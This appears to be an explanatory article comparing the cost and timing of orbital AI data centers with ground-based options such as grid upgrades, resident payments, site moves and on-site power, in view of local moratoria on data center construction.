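If companies can't build on the ground at all, orbit only has to cost less than customers are willing to pay. If customers paid $50 billion a year per gigawatt, orbit would roughly break even with today's technology, though AI prices would have to stay that high for five years. At $12 billion to $13 billion a year, it would lose a great deal of money.

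Nishball and colleagues model a shortage of this kind in their "Elon Musk" scenario. Ground construction peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades, so many companies turn to orbit, and the costs of orbital and ground data centers become nearly equal by the early 2030s. Local opposition would have to spread far beyond the places that voted in November to cause such a shortage.

### Cheaper responses on the ground

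A developer facing opposition has several options that cost less than orbit would even at $250 per kilogram.

| Response | Extra cost for 1 GW over five years |
|---|---|
| Pay for grid upgrades, at the Arizona rate | $0.6 billion |
| Pay 125,000 residents $1,000 a year each | $0.6 billion |
| Move to another site and lose six months | $2–2.5 billion |
| Generate power on site | From a saving of $0.8 billion to a cost of $4.9 billion |
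| Use orbit at $250 per kg | $10.6 billion |
| Use orbit with 2026 technology | $193 billion |

Paying for the grid addresses the complaint about electricity bills. Corio says Google prepays for grid upgrades over 15 to 20 years in more than nine states. It also posts bonds to pay for restoring the land. She blames much of the backlash on newer, less experienced developers. TechRadar points out that established companies such as Oracle have met resistance too, so good conduct doesn't guarantee approval.

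Companies already pay large premiums to secure capacity on the ground. Oracle has committed at least $3.65 billion to support 1.4 GW at a campus in Michigan, or $2.6 billion per gigawatt. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, orbit would cost four times that premium.

Developers can also pay residents directly, and President Trump has proposed a community dividend of this kind. Cochise County, where SpaceX wants to build, has about 125,000 people. Giving each of them $1,000 a year would cost $125 million, about 1% of the revenue from 1 GW at ordinary prices. Monterey Park's residents would have received the equivalent of $83 each in tax revenue, so developers could offer much more. Some people would still refuse, since money doesn't make a generator quieter or the air cleaner. A dividend would probably work best where people mainly object to putting up with a data center while a distant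 company takes the profit.

Moving is often simpler, because former cryptocurrency mines already have grid connections and permitted substations. Converting them costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, about the same as building at a new grid-connected site. Nishball and colleagues count about 5 GW of contracted conversions by the end of 2027. The investor Martin Casado argued in November that construction and regulatory hurdles could push operators to other countries or into space, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026). A foreign site may need export licenses for its chips, and residents there can also object.

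On-site power avoids the wait for a large grid connection, but it can make local opposition worse. Forethought's cheapest ground design combines solar panels with gas backup and costs slightly less than a grid connection. Its most expensive one can run entirely on solar panels and batteries. Gas turbines produce the exhaust that people in Southaven complain about, and solar panels for 1 GW need a lot of land. A developer with a remote site could accept either drawback, but in a suburb, paying for a grid connection would be a better choice.

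### Which would be ready first

Musk expects the first Starmind launch in the third quarter of 2027. A six-month moratorium that voters approved on 3 November would end before then, around May, unless officials extend it. Oregon's permit freeze and New York's one-year pause should also be over by mid-July, around the start of that quarter. If Governor-elect Hinojosa stops permits in Texas until new laws take effect, her freeze would last until September.

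When SpaceX filed for its stock market listing in May, it gave 2028 as the earliest date for the first launch. In August Musk moved the launch up to the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028", according to OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says*, and in November he moved it up again, to the third quarter. Even if it happens on time, the first launch won't replace a campus on the ground, because one gigawatt needs 140 to 180 full Starship loads of AI1 satellites. That is about a year of launches at the rate agencies have cleared, or roughly three years at one launch a week.

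A ground developer could wait out a six-month moratorium and still finish sooner than an orbital one. The industry usually takes two years to build 100 MW, so the first part of a campus would open in mid-2029. SpaceX could build much faster on the ground, as it did in Memphis, if it had the permits and power. In Forethought's slow scenario, only about 4 GW reaches orbit by the end of 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 GW is in orbit by the end of 2030, but this requires more than 10,000 launches in one year.

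A developer blocked by a permanent ban like Monterey Park's can build elsewhere, though orbital computing could eventually arrive while the ban is still in force. Even if Ohio voters approve a statewide cap in November 2027, companies could build large data centers in other states before Starmind reached a gigawatt. Orbit would be the faster choice only if most of the places with enough land and power refused data centers.
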